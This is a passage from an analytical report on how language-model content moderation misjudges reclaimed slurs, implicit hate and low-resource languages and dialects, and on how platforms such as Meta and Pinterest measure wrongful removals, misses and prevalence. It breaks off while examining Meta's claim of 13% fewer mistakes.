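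In another comparison, which did not use the majority vote, Chance and colleagues compared Perspective's scores with the share of annotators in the same study who would want a moderation system to report the post. Annotators answered twice, once imagining an author from the group and once imagining an outsider. For the n-word, the average difference was 0.42 when they imagined a Black author and only 0.14 when they imagined an outsider. Perspective gave no post containing the word a score below 0.40, in effect scoring everyone who used it as an outsider. The other two words did not follow this pattern. Perspective's scores for the f-word fitted both assumptions about equally badly, and its scores for the b-word fitted insiders slightly better.

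### Adding a definition to the prompt

The obvious fix for a model that misreads reclaimed slurs is to explain them in the policy prompt. Chance and Chang tried this with six of the eight systems. For ShieldGemma, they added a statement that reclaimed language is not a violation to its hate speech policy.

ShieldGemma's F1 rose from 0.45 to 0.64, the largest gain of any system they tested. Here F1 combines precision (P), the share of posts the model treated as reclaimed that really were, with recall (R), the share of reclaimed posts that it recognised:

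F1 = 2 × P × R / (P + R)

The repaired model's F1 of 0.64, where 1 is perfect, is lower than the score from switching off the hate speech rule and treating every post in this collection as reclaimed. That approach would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, which gives an F1 of 0.74.

The added statement lowered ShieldGemma's violation scores for both kinds of post, by an average of 0.13 for reclaimed uses and 0.06 for derogatory ones. For the n-word, the two drops were almost the same (0.15 and 0.13). For the b-word, the scores of derogatory posts fell further than those of reclaimed posts. Some of the overall difference may reflect better judgment, probably on the f-word, but most of the improvement came from flagging fewer posts of both kinds. Raising a platform's threshold from 0.5 to about 0.6 would have much the same effect, and either change would let through more real abuse.

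The other systems received full definitions of "reclaimed" and "derogatory" and an instruction to assume that the author belonged to the group. F1 improved for GPT-4o, Gemma 2 and the system labelled as OpenAI's moderation service, but fell for Llama 3.1 8B and WildChat. Gemma 2 improved most reliably, with more corrected labels than new mistakes for all three words.

The definitions had a stronger effect on the models' written reasons. Without them, the models cited details such as emoji, hashtags or an affectionate tone, but when the definitions were included, the models repeated phrases from the prompt, whichever verdict they gave. "Reclamatory", a word that appeared only in the longer prompt, became the most characteristic term in their explanations of why an n-word post was *derogatory*. A platform that passed such reasons on to users would appear to have considered the exception for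 reclaimed speech carefully, even where the definition had not helped the model apply it.

Chance and Chang go further than their evidence when they conclude that definitions can't supply the contextual judgment this task needs. They tested one set of definitions on models mostly from 2024. They also classed Llama Guard 3 as impossible to steer and didn't change its categories, although Meta designed the original Llama Guard to accept new ones. Step-by-step prompts have helped models distinguish people who quote a prohibited view from people who hold it, so worked examples or guided questions may help models judge reclaimed slurs better than definitions do.

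### Abuse without the usual words

A model that reacts to particular words will also miss abuse that avoids them. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services in 2024 with more than five million queries. One of its four datasets, ToxiGen, consists largely of implicit hate, which demeans a group without slurs or swearing. One example claims that people's worth correlates with the melanin in their skin. Another dataset, HateXplain, contains short posts with explicit language. Half of each dataset was hateful and half was not.

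| Service | Implicit: hateful texts missed | Implicit: harmless texts flagged | Explicit: hateful texts missed | Explicit: harmless texts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 33% | 6% | 9% | 41% |
| Google | 36% | 39% | 4% | 77% |
| Amazon | 52% | 7% | 20% | 44% |
| Microsoft | 64% | 16% | 10% | 61% |
| Perspective API | 75% | 1% | 21% | 42% |

All five services missed far more hate in the implicit set and wrongly flagged far more harmless posts in the explicit one. Hartmann and colleagues then estimated how much each word contributed to the errors. Words such as "gay", "jews" and "muslim" made the services more likely to label harmless sentences as hate, while "lucky", "health" and "brave" made them more likely to miss hateful ones. The harmless texts that the services flagged included reclaimed slurs, dialect and replies that challenged someone else's hatred.

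Wrongful removals and misses can therefore affect the same people. A gay user might lose a post for using a reclaimed slur about himself, while a politely worded post arguing that gay people are a danger to children stays up. A test for only one kind of error would detect only one of these mistakes.

Some of the misses come from the threshold rather than the model. Perspective missed 75% of the implicit hate, but it would score a random hateful text above a random harmless one about 83% of the time. A lower threshold would have caught much more of the implicit hate. But a platform that lowered it for every post would also remove more of the harmless explicit posts, 42% of which Perspective already flagged.

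The labels in these datasets are also imperfect, particularly in ToxiGen, which is partly machine-written. Two of the researchers reread a sample of the errors and judged that 7% to 12% of the "missed" texts were not hateful, which is too few to explain miss rates of 33% to 75%.

OpenAI has replaced the version tested here, and current language models should be better at recognising a polite insult. But Chance and Chang found that the newer service gave a hate score close to zero to many of the b-word posts that annotators considered derogatory.

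### When the platform doesn't know who is speaking

A platform could defend its model by arguing that nobody can tell a reclaimed slur from an attack without knowing who wrote it, and that the platform usually doesn't know. The annotators' answers partly support this, since they often changed depending on the imagined author.

Chance and colleagues reject having the platform infer each author's race or sexuality because it would support surveillance, and the objection seems right. A list of users whom software has labelled gay would be dangerous in many countries, and the labels would often be wrong. Asking users to declare their identity avoids the guessing, but anyone who wanted to use slurs freely could lie.

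Not knowing who wrote a post is also a poor reason to assume the author is an outsider. Davidson and colleagues found the variant of the n-word they studied in about 2.25% of 1.1 million black-aligned tweets and 0.15% of 14.5 million white-aligned ones, or roughly 25,000 and 22,000 tweets. The black-aligned users wrote only 7% of all the tweets but more than half of those containing the word. The groups are based on how people write rather than who they are, and the data leaves out everyone whose language fell between the two. Even so, a model that treats every user of the word as an outsider would probably be wrong about half the time.

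A better rule would depend less on the author's identity. Annotators tended to treat a post they considered derogatory the same way regardless of who wrote it. Whether the author aimed the slur at themselves was also one of the better predictors of whether annotators would report a post. These results suggest a policy prompt that asks whether the post uses the word to demean someone, though the samples were too small for firm conclusions. Under that rule, "I'm a big black bitch and I love it!", a real post from the collection, would stay up whoever wrote it.

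The platform can also give the model context it already has, such as whether two accounts follow each other, how the other person replied and whether anyone reported the post. None of this requires a guess about race. Hartmann and colleagues cite earlier research in which information about the sender and the situation improved moderation.

Some posts will remain ambiguous even then. Chance and Chang recommend sending them to human reviewers, but if people from the community can't agree on a post, the verdict will depend heavily on which reviewer gets it. When a slur has no clear target, leaving the post up seems the better default. The platform can still act if the person the slur was meant for complains.

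## Errors across languages and regions

African American English is a variety of English, which models are trained on more than any other language. Researchers have much less evidence about Swahili, Bengali or Moroccan Arabic, but it suggests that models make more mistakes in those languages.

### Why errors rise where text is scarce

A language is called "low-resource" if developers have little text in it to train on. The Center for Democracy & Technology (2025), a US policy group, counts Maghrebi Arabic, Swahili, Tamil and Quechua among them, though millions of people speak each one. A model trained on little Swahili text has had few examples of Swahili threats, and few of posts that quote a threat to condemn it.

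The model also has more difficulty processing the words. Software first splits text into fragments called tokens, and the list of possible tokens reflects the training text. A common English word is usually one token, while a Swahili word may be split into several. In Swahili, "nitakupiga" means "I will hit you" and "sitakupiga" means "I will not hit you". If the splits fall in the wrong places, the model has to infer that difference from tokens that were rare in its training text.

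Developers often make up for the lack of good multilingual tests by translating English ones, as *AprielGuard* (2025) did using machine translation. Translation can introduce errors. In *Cross-Lingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), native Swahili speakers found that software had turned "Sikh" into "Msikh". Even a correctly translated test still contains English insults, and *BabelSafe* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) argues that translated tests lose the expressions people actually use. Mistranslating a post can also do direct harm. At a panel reported in Digital Watch's *WS #219 Generative AI Llms in Content Moderation Rights Risks* (2025), Marwa Fatafta of the digital-rights group Access Now said that Facebook had mistranslated a Palestinian construction worker's Arabic post as a threat, which led to his wrongful detention.

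Many people don't write their language in its standard script. South Asian users overwhelmingly type dialectal Bengali in Latin letters, according to *5-Dialects-BN* (2026). Spelling varies from writer to writer, and people often switch to English mid-sentence. A model trained on standard Bengali text may recognise little of this writing.

Recognising some offensive words takes local knowledge. *Mod-Guide* (Das, Alam and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of "upojati", a Bengali term for Indigenous groups that many of their members find offensive. An outsider would not realise this from its literal meaning, "sub-nation".

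A platform may not notice any of these failures, because it has too few labelled posts to test on. *ALTO* (Zhang, Nyagwencha et al., 2026) found only 17 examples of online abuse of women in an existing sample of 45,000 posts from Kenya. If a model missed eight of those 17, its true miss rate could be anywhere from about 26% to 69%. The labels may also be wrong. *Automated Moderation Is Here to Stay—Accountability Must Keep Pace* (York and McSherry, 2026), a post for the digital-rights group EFF, cites the Center for Democracy & Technology's finding that Maghrebi Arabic and Swahili datasets contain inconsistent and inaccurate labels, partly because companies hired few annotators who speak those languages.

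More data would help with most of these problems, but it costs money. *Think Outside the Data* (2025), which draws on interviews with 22 experts, points out that companies often have little financial reason to invest in moderation for less profitable markets.

### Wrongful removals and misses in the same language

The most informative recent comparison is by Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026), in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. They ran five freely available systems on test sentences in eleven languages, which native speakers had written or checked. The harmless sentences were deliberate look-alikes, such as ones that quote hate to condemn it. The hateful ones contained no slurs, swearing or explicit insults. These are some of the results for an older type of toxicity classifier and two guard models from 2025:

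| Language | Classifier: harmless flagged | Classifier: hate missed | Qwen3Guard 8B: harmless flagged | Qwen3Guard 8B: hate missed | PolyGuard: harmless flagged | PolyGuard: hate missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 52% | 42% | 26% | 9% | 61% | 1% |
| Mandarin | 62% | 19% | 23% | 24% | 61% | 6% |
| French | 42% | 54% | 30% | 12% | 63% | 5% |
| Arabic | 44% | 52% | 29% | 63% | 69% | 16% |
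| Hindi in Latin letters | 58% | 19% | 20% | 77% | 57% | 40% |

The sentences were chosen to be difficult, so error rates on ordinary posts should be much lower. The differences between languages matter more than the error rates themselves.

In Arabic, PolyGuard flagged 69% of the harmless sentences, its highest rate in any language, and missed hate almost three times as often as in any other language except Hindi. The high rate of false alarms could be due to chance, since that rate varied no more between languages than chance would produce, but the difference in misses is too large to be explained that way.

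Moving PolyGuard's threshold would only trade missed hateful sentences for wrongly flagged harmless ones, or the reverse. PolyGuard gave a random hateful English sentence a higher score than a random harmless one 87% of the time. In Arabic it did so 59% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Individual native speakers judged the Arabic sentences correctly about 86% of the time, averaged over the hateful and harmless ones, so the sentences were possible to judge.

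The Hindi results show why a company should never publish false positives without also publishing misses. Both guard models missed more hate in romanised Hindi than in any other language, but they also flagged the fewest harmless sentences there, so false positives alone would suggest that they treated Hindi speakers best. A simple keyword list, with its Hindi entries in the Devanagari script, had no false positives because it flagged nothing, including the hateful sentences.

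A larger model can also improve on average while getting worse in some languages. The 8B version of Qwen3Guard missed 9% of hate in English, down from 15% for the smallest version, but 63% in Arabic, up from 50%. The larger model flagged fewer harmless Arabic sentences, but its ability to tell them from hateful ones barely changed.

These guard models were built to check requests to chatbots, and Sabadin and colleagues gave them no platform rule to apply. Each language had only about 20 sentence patterns for the hateful cases, which limits precision. All three researchers have ties to Tuteliq, which builds systems to detect harmful behaviour, so they have an interest in the paper's argument that current systems rely too much on the form of a message. The measured error rates don't depend on that argument, and the researchers released their code and the results for every sentence.

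### Results for dialects and smaller languages

None of those eleven languages is truly low-resource, so the test may understate the problem. Zhang and colleagues worked with civil society groups in Jordan, French-speaking West Africa and Kenya. People sent in abusive posts through messaging apps, and the researchers added posts from X containing keywords the groups had chosen. Women who were native speakers then labelled 3,022 posts in Levantine Arabic, African French and Swahili.

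Existing systems, including Perspective API and gpt-oss-safeguard, missed much of the abuse, especially when it was indirect. Errors were much more common in Swahili than in the other two languages. Further training on the new posts improved detection. The keyword search was more likely to find posts with recognisable terms, so models might miss an even larger share of abuse that doesn't use them.

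Accuracy in Arabic depends on the dialect. In *ArabicDialectSafety*, Zaghouani, Biswas and colleagues (2026) collected 24,051 prompts in Modern Standard Arabic and five regional dialects. They trained a small classifier on 70% of the prompts and tested it on another 20%. Its F1 score was at least 0.95 in every variety except Moroccan, where it was 0.85. The overall score was 0.95, so a company that tested Arabic as a single language would have missed the weaker result in Moroccan.

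The same study compared the classifier with four small language models, which were given only 14 examples in the prompt. They scored between 0.70 and 0.74. Zaghouani and colleagues call these "frontier" models in their summary, but they had only 7 to 9 billion parameters, so the result is weak evidence about the systems Meta or OpenAI would use. A simple program that counted words and letter sequences scored 0.93, which suggests that many of the prompts could be classified from their wording alone. Real posts would probably be harder to classify.

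Guard models also miss a lot of unsafe material in other languages, even when they are usually right about what they flag. *SingGuard* reports that in each of two multilingual prompt sets, about 95% of the prompts Llama Guard 3 flagged were unsafe, but the model missed 42% of the unsafe prompts in one set and 71% in the other.

The main problem for regional Bengali is still a lack of tests. More than 270 million people speak Bengali, yet *BIDWESH* (2025) found little or no earlier work on hate speech in its regional dialects. *BanglaDial-Abuse* (2026) adds 1,000 abusive sentences, 250 each in Standard Bengali and three regional varieties. That is enough to detect a large difference in miss rates between varieties, but not a small one. Because every sentence is abusive, researchers can't use the collection to measure wrongful removals.

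Small samples also make rankings of languages unreliable. Sabadin and colleagues simulated ten languages with the same 10% error rate and 100 test cases each. On average, the best and worst languages still appeared 9 percentage points apart. They estimate that detecting an error rate 10 points higher takes about 200 cases per language, and detecting one 5 points higher takes about 800. A platform needs that many harmless posts and that many violating posts in each language.

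These results are a reason for caution about Meta's claim that its new systems work in languages spoken by 98% of people online. PolyGuard was still close to guessing in Arabic and Hindi, although its developers trained it on both. Meta's claim also doesn't account for differences within a language. Someone who writes Moroccan Arabic or romanised Bengali may get much worse results than someone who writes the standard form. Meta could support its claim by publishing false positive and miss rates for each language and its main dialects.

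### Where language models do better

Language models only have to improve on the software they replace, which was often poor. In the test by Sabadin and colleagues, the classifier ranked hateful sentences above harmless ones only slightly more often than chance in most languages. Its average, excluding Arabic and Hindi, was about 58%, compared with 81% for each of the two larger guard models.

Those two models did better than the classifier in every language except romanised Hindi. In romanised Hindi, the classifier and PolyGuard flagged nearly the same share of harmless sentences, but the classifier missed less than half as much hate as PolyGuard did. A platform with many users who write romanised Hindi would have made moderation worse by replacing the classifier with PolyGuard.

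*What Majority Labels Hide* (2026), which introduces a dataset of Arabic YouTube comments, cites work in which recent language models with no task-specific training matched or beat specially trained classifiers on several hate speech tests. It also cites evidence that the models tend to label ambiguous posts offensive, which would produce wrongful removals.

Whether a trained classifier or a language model works better seems to depend on how many labelled posts exist. Zaghouani and colleagues' classifier did better with nearly 17,000 training examples. *AfriHate* (2025), which covers 15 African languages, suggests that language models may detect hate better where such examples are scarce, as in Yorùbá. Even five examples can help a language model. They raised the average F1 of Mistral 7B, a small model from 2023, from 13 to 39 out of 100. That is still low, but newer models score much higher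 without examples, and any platform could collect five.

### Arabic and Hebrew on Meta's platforms

The best-known case of unequal moderation between languages predates language models. After the violence in Israel and Palestine in May 2021, Meta commissioned a review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility (BSR), which published it in September 2022. According to Cristiano's *The Platformicide of Palestine 2021–2025* (2026), BSR found that Meta had enforced its rules too heavily in Arabic. The Press Council of South Africa's *Unprecedented surge in hate speech against Palestinians on digital platforms* reports that BSR also found Meta had no working classifiers for hate speech and violent content in Hebrew, so it removed too little of it. Arabic speakers could therefore have harmless posts removed while Hebrew posts attacking them stayed up.

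Documents leaked by the former employee Frances Haugen contain similar evidence. York and McSherry repeat the most striking figure, that Meta's software for detecting terrorist content wrongly deleted nonviolent Arabic posts 77% of the time. *Facebook Is Everywhere; Its Moderation Is Nowhere Close* traces the figure to an internal document from December 2020 and reports that a Facebook spokesperson said it was wrong. The figure most likely means that 77% of the posts the software flagged were harmless, a precision of 23%. If it were the false positive rate, the software would have been deleting most ordinary Arabic posts.

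During the fighting in May 2021, Instagram briefly banned the hashtag #AlAqsa, which refers to the mosque in Jerusalem. The company apologised and said it had confused the mosque with a terrorist group, according to MPR News' *Facebook's language gaps weaken screening of hate, terrorism* (2021).

In October 2023, Meta added reviewers for Hebrew and Arabic. In July 2024, it stopped automatically treating the Arabic word "shaheed" as praise when people used it about someone on its list of dangerous individuals. The word is usually translated as "martyr", but Palestinians also use it to mourn civilians. Meta has also said it was working to send posts to reviewers who know the relevant Arabic dialect, according to The Express Tribune's *Report accuses Meta of systematically suppressing Palestinian content* (2026).

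After the war in Gaza began, Meta made a change in the opposite direction, lowering the threshold at which its software acted on content. Fatafta said at the 2025 panel that the threshold for Arabic fell from 85% to 25% during crises. If the scores were calibrated, a threshold of 85% would mean treating a wrongful action as almost six times as harmful as a miss, while 25% would mean treating a miss as three times as harmful as a wrongful action. According to Cristiano, Meta's announcement concerned which posts it would recommend, so the posts affected would have lost reach rather than disappeared, and their authors may never have noticed.

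Complaints about Hebrew moderation have also continued. The Palestinian digital-rights group 7amleh counted more than 2.5 million harmful Hebrew posts in 2024, but it found them with its own AI system, which also makes errors. York and McSherry report that researchers in the region still consider Arabic moderation overzealous. No published figure shows whether Meta's precision in Arabic is now better than 23%, or whether language models have changed it.

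### Complaints from Palestinians and South Asia

In June 2026, 7amleh published Cristiano's study of 3,520 cases of restricted Palestinian content on Facebook and Instagram. Users who believed Meta had treated them wrongly submitted the cases through 7amleh's reporting website between January 2021 and December 2025. The Express Tribune carried a news agency's account of the study in August 2026.

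The sample was not random, as Cristiano acknowledges, so it can't show how often Meta restricts Palestinian posts by mistake or whether it does so more often than with other groups' posts. It is more useful for identifying which rules and penalties cause problems. Among the 1,144 cases where the researchers could identify the rule, 57% involved Meta's policy on dangerous organisations and individuals. The share was 71% for journalists. The policy allows neutral reporting, but a reporter in Gaza can hardly cover the war without naming groups on Meta's list.

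Meta reversed its decision in 926 cases, or 26%, after 7amleh raised them. These are the study's strongest evidence of wrongful action. Outsiders can't easily assess the rest, because only 620 cases came with a screenshot of the content that Meta had acted on. The researchers could tell which rule Meta had applied in only 32.5% of cases. The Express Tribune described these as cases involving "an identifiable policy violation", which could be misread to mean that the other posts broke no rule.

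Meta admitted to 14 incorrect removals before October 7, 2023, and 248 after. Cristiano concludes that moderation became less accurate, which is plausible given the lower thresholds, but Meta may also have become more willing to admit mistakes. The change to the "shaheed" rule seems to have helped, since cases involving the word became less common afterwards, though the whole dataset contains only 17 of them.

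Reports from South Asia mostly describe misses. *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*, published in July 2026 by the Association for Progressive Communications, a network of civil society groups, responds to Meta's plan to replace human reviewers. It draws on earlier investigations and incidents rather than new measurements. In one 2024 investigation, testers submitted 22 advertisements in Hindi, Gujarati, Kannada, Bengali and English that insulted Muslims and called for their elimination. Meta approved 14, and three more after small changes.

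APC also cites the 2018 anti-Muslim riots in Sri Lanka, in which three people reportedly died. A consultancy hired by Meta later found that Facebook had only two people to review posts in Sinhala, the country's main language. The case shows how dangerous misses can be. It also shows that human moderation in smaller languages was sometimes almost nonexistent, so even a mediocre language model could be an improvement.

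Amnesty International's *Bangladesh* (2026) describes a rise in inflammatory posts about parties and minorities before the country's February election. Bangladesh's telecoms regulator asked Meta to strengthen its moderation in Bengali, according to JURIST's *Amnesty International warns Meta policies may fuel violence in Bangladesh*.

Neither Cristiano nor APC separates decisions by language models from those by older software or people. Cristiano's cases end three months before Meta announced its wider rollout, and most of APC's examples are older still. Both describe problems that Meta's new systems have to solve, but they can't show whether the new systems make those problems better or worse.

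### Giving the model local knowledge

Das and colleagues tried to supply some of the missing knowledge with Mod-Guide, a tool that gives feedback on posts about Hindus, the largest religious minority in Bangladesh, and the Chakma, the country's largest Indigenous minority.

The researchers first recruited 11 members of each community. For about a month in late 2024, the participants shared posts in private Facebook and WhatsApp groups and explained why they found them hurtful. The researchers asked for examples that the majority, or a platform's moderators, tended to dismiss as harmless. They collected 132 examples with explanations, 53 about Hindus and 79 about the Chakma.

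Mod-Guide passes this material to GPT-4 through retrieval-augmented generation. Software cuts the examples and explanations into short passages and converts each into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. When a user enters a post, the software finds the two passages closest in meaning and adds them to the prompt. GPT-4 replies in Bengali in one of five roles, such as a teacher who suggests better wording or a judge who decides whether the post should stay up. The community can add or correct an explanation without retraining the model.

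Two experts, one from each community, compared GPT-4's answers with and without the retrieved passages for ten randomly chosen posts. The Hindu expert thought GPT-4's answers without the passages were mostly correct but shallow. When a post claimed that Hindus should not worship idols, GPT-4 recommended respect for other beliefs but didn't explain what idols mean to Hindus. With the passages, it explained that some Hindus use idols to express devotion.

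One post reviewed by the Chakma expert told people who wanted the army to leave the hills, where most Chakma live, that they didn't know what they were talking about. Without retrieval, GPT-4 found nothing insensitive in it. When retrieval supplied the community's explanations, GPT-4 called the post dismissive, which the expert considered more accurate. But with or without retrieval, GPT-4 missed a vulgar insult to Indigenous women in another post, written as a romanised abbreviation.

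Fifteen people from majority and minority groups then chose which of the five roles' answers was most useful. Indigenous and Bengali participants preferred different roles, while religion made no detectable difference. The sample is very small, and the reported results compare the roles only with one another, so they don't show whether users found the retrieved knowledge helpful.

The larger weakness is that the test posts came from the same collection that the software searched. Mod-Guide could retrieve an explanation written about the same post it was assessing, which would rarely happen on a real platform. The collection also contains only posts that people found hurtful, so the study can't measure how often Mod-Guide would wrongly flag harmless ones.

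Mod-Guide's verdicts would also be poor grounds for removal. Many Muslims believe that idol worship is wrong, and a platform that deleted every post saying so would suppress religious opinion. Das and colleagues present the tool as a way to give feedback before publication, which suits such posts better.

The same method could help prevent wrongful removals if the collection included harmless posts that models tend to misread. For example, an explanation of how Palestinians use "shaheed" in mourning would give a model context for leaving a funeral notice up. Das and colleagues did not test this, but a platform could do so at little expense using posts it has already restored on appeal.

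## Counting wrongful removals and misses on a whole platform

A test on a few hundred sentences can show that a model treats some languages or dialects worse than others, but not how many people its mistakes affect. To work that out, a company also needs to know how many posts its users publish and what share of them break the rules (the prevalence).

### A billion posts

Suppose users publish a billion posts and 0.5% of them break the rules. The moderating model catches 90% of those and wrongly removes 0.1% of the posts that follow the rules.

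| | Posts that break the rules | Posts that don't | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Removed | 4,500,000 | 995,000 | 5,495,000 |
| Left up | 500,000 | 994,005,000 | 994,505,000 |
| Total | 5,000,000 | 995,000,000 | 1,000,000,000 |

Precision is 4,500,000 / 5,495,000, or about 82%, so nearly one removal in five is a mistake. Yet the model makes the right decision on 99.85% of all posts. A program that never removed anything would be right on 99.5%, so overall accuracy is almost useless here.

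Precision also depends on the share of posts that break the rules. If half the posts in a test set did, the same model would have a precision of 99.9%. *Decision Quality Evaluation Framework at Pinterest* (Tian, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) describes such a balanced test set for adult content. A balanced set is sensible for comparing prompts, but precision measured on it would greatly overstate the precision users experience.

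Suppose one community writes 5% of the posts. Its members break the rules as often as everyone else, and the model catches the same share of their violations. But it wrongly removes 0.3% of their harmless posts, compared with 0.1% for other users. The community then accounts for 149,250 of the platform's 1,094,500 wrongful removals, or about 14%. Of the 374,250 community posts the model removes, 225,000 broke the rules, so precision for the community is about 60%.

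Precision for the whole platform falls only from 82% to 80%, which a company could easily attribute to chance. But a member of the community who publishes 1,000 harmless posts would lose three of them instead of one.

### Why misses are harder to count

When a platform removes a post, it usually notifies the author, who may complain or appeal. The company can also check a sample of its removals. In the first example, 18% of removals are mistakes, so about 1,700 labelled removals are enough to estimate that share to within 10% of its true value.

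Nobody gets a notice when a moderation system misses violating content. Users report some misses, but Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*, note that people under-report many harms and may not report content they went looking for. At Pinterest, where they work, the prevalence of violating content correlates only weakly with confirmed user reports.

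The company therefore has to sample the posts it left up. In the example, about one in 2,000 of these is a miss. The number of posts to label is

n = 1.96² × (1 − p) / (p × d²)

Here p is the share of misses, d is the acceptable error as a fraction of p, and 1.96 corresponds to 95% confidence. With p = 0.0005 and d = 0.1, n is about 768,000 posts. Labelling them at one post a minute would take 12,800 hours, and the sample would contain only about 384 misses.

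Estimates of the miss rate are less precise for small groups. A random sample of that size would include about 38,400 posts from the community that writes 5% of the total, with about 19 misses among them. The margin of error on its miss rate would be about 45%. For a group that writes 0.1% of posts, the sample would most likely contain no misses at all. Measuring the rate to within 10% in each of 100 languages would take nearly 77 million labels.

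Pinterest reduces the work by sampling posts more often if they have many views or a high risk score from its safety models. It then weights each sampled post to correct for its chance of selection. In three policy areas, this found 6 to 11 times as many violations per sample as selecting by views alone. The method probably helps least with the misses that matter most here, such as a threat that the safety models scored as harmless. That post has little chance of selection, and if it is selected, its large weight makes the estimate unstable.

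Labelling mistakes cause even more trouble. If labellers recognise every violation but mistake 0.1% of harmless posts for violations, they will put the share of misses in the example at about 0.15%, three times the true figure. Dobi and colleagues describe a standard correction:

true share = (measured share − f) / (r − f)

Here f is the labellers' false positive rate and r is the share of violations they recognise. Suppose r is 90%, f is 0.1% and the measured share of violations is 0.145%. The formula correctly gives a true share of 0.05%. If the company believed f was 0.12%, it would calculate a share of about 0.03%. To use the correction on such rare events, a company has to know its labellers' false positive rate very precisely.

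Language models make much larger samples affordable. Pinterest uses one to label its samples, which Dobi and colleagues report cut the cost by more than 90%. Meta announced in its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) that it had also started using AI to help measure prevalence.

The labelling model may make the same mistakes as the moderating model. If both classify "he should sleep lightly this week" as harmless, the threat stays up and the company counts it as a correct decision. Pinterest keeps its labelling model separate from its enforcement models and sends a random part of each sample to people. Meta did not say in its announcement whether it uses the same model for both tasks.

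### What prevalence by views leaves out

Meta's published prevalence figure is the share of views, not posts, that go to violating content. Facebook (2019) compared it to measuring pollutants in the air, on the reasoning that content does harm by being seen. A post's chance of entering the sample therefore rises in proportion to its views. This makes sense for viral posts, but a post with a neighbour's address and a threat will almost never enter the sample if only a dozen people see it, even though one of them may act on it.

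The figure also includes views a post received before the company removed it. It therefore measures slow enforcement as well as misses, and nobody can calculate the number of missed posts from it.

It is still much more informative than the share of removals that software made before any user reported the post. For hate speech, that share rose from 23.6% to over 97%, but Facebook (2021) acknowledged that it "doesn't tell us what we are missing". If users reported none of 5 million violations, a model that found only one of them would still score 100%.

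### Who decides what counts as a mistake

All these measurements depend on reference labels, the verdicts that a company treats as correct. Meta has people label samples of removed posts for its precision figures. Two people may review the same post, with a third breaking any tie, according to Meta's *Precision* (2025).

Pinterest ranks its labellers in what Tian and colleagues call a "Pyramid of Truth". The people who wrote the policy are at the top, followed by highly trained specialists, lead reviewers, and then ordinary reviewers and models. The specialists label a small reference set, and the company tests everyone else against it. The company also measures how often labellers agree with one another. Labellers who agree with one another but differ from the specialists probably share a misunderstanding of the rule, while disagreement among labellers may mean the rule itself is unclear.

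As with the reclaimed slurs, a majority vote on a post is close to arbitrary when opinion is evenly split. If 5% of a test set were such posts, even an excellent model would probably score no more than about 97.5%.

Using a majority vote to decide the correct answer also favours models trained on reviewers' past decisions, as Meta's are. A model that has learned to predict what most reviewers would decide will match the majority more often than a typical reviewer does. It can therefore make "fewer mistakes than humans" without understanding posts any better.

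Moderators often disagree, at least on contentious subjects. *The Gray Area* (Alipour, Phadke and colleagues, 2026) studied 4.3 million log entries from 24 mostly political or controversial Reddit communities. About one in seven moderation actions belonged to a case in which two moderators made opposite decisions. That share may be higher than on Reddit as a whole because of the communities chosen. But when only one moderator looked at a comment, the logs could not show whether a colleague would have disagreed.

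The researchers then asked six language models to judge 24,000 of these cases, half ending in removal and half in approval. The best model, Llama 70B, had an F1 score of about 0.61 on decisions that no human moderator had disputed, and about 0.51, hardly better than guessing, where moderators had disagreed. The models saw the community's rules but not the conversation around the comment. The researchers also treated the last moderator's decision as correct, so some of the low score may come from arbitrary labels.

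One remedy, proposed in *Rethinking Ground Truth* (2026), is to report results separately for posts on which labellers agree and posts on which they don't. To do this, a company would have to keep each labeller's vote, because it could not rely on the model to identify contested posts. *Two Uncertainties Are Not One* (2026) warns that a model's uncertainty can be inversely related to human disagreement, making it most confident about some of the posts that divide people. If a platform sends reviewers only the posts its model is unsure about, they might not see satire and reclaimed slurs.

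### Meta's figures for its whole platform

Meta's first worldwide precision figures, published in its *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), were more than 90% for Facebook and more than 87% for Instagram. Meta also announced that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of all content. Both figures describe the same mistakes, but precision reflects them as a share of removals, while the 0.1% figure is a share of everything users posted, most of which was never at risk of removal. In the invented example, the same 995,000 wrongful removals are 18% of removals and 0.1% of posts.

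Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*, repeats Meta's totals for wrongful removals that quarter, more than 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram. The two platforms together averaged about 570,000 a day.

Precision was about 91% on Facebook and 92% on Instagram at the end of June 2026, according to Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026). Facebook's overall precision did not fall sharply while language models took over a large share of human review, and Instagram's seems to have improved by several percentage points. But the figures combine decisions by language models, older software and human reviewers, so they can't show which of the three improved.

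The averages also combine very different kinds of removal. Meta's *False Positive Volume* (2025) explains that Facebook acts on hundreds of millions of spam posts a quarter but fewer than 10 million posts for violence and incitement. If precision were 93% on 300 million spam removals and only 50% on 10 million removals for violence, the overall figure would still be about 92%. Meta already calculates precision separately for different harms, so it could publish those figures without new measurement.

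A quarterly average can also hide a brief rise in mistakes. In late 2025, a bug briefly more than doubled wrongful removals at Meta, which described its rate of mistakes as otherwise consistent.

Changes in labelling can change the figures even if users' posts stay the same. Meta's estimate of the share of Instagram views that went to nudity and sexual activity rose by about half in late 2025, from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11%. The company attributed the apparent increase to better training and new procedures for the reviewers who label its samples.

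On Facebook, the same measure fell from 0.10–0.11% to 0.07–0.08% by the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits language models with closing gaps in enforcement. It may be right, but in March it announced that it would use AI in measuring prevalence for its next reports. If the AI labels content more leniently than the earlier method did, some of the fall could come from the change in measurement. Labelling one old sample with both methods would show whether it does.

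### Testing the claim of 13% fewer mistakes

Meta's best-known figures compare models with people. The company told the Guardian in November 2026 that in its latest tests, its newer systems on average make 13% fewer mistakes than humans "when enforcing against violating content" and find 10% more actual violations. The Decoder, summarising a Financial Times report, gives the same percentages for tests since March.

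Neither percentage has a published baseline. Suppose human reviewers found 4.5 million of 5 million violations, as in the first example. Finding 10% more would bring the total to 4.95 million and cut misses by 90%, from 500,000 to 50,000. If the reviewers had found only half the violations, the same improvement would cut misses by 10%.

The meaning of "13% fewer mistakes" depends on what Meta counted. With the first set of assumptions, there are at least three possibilities:

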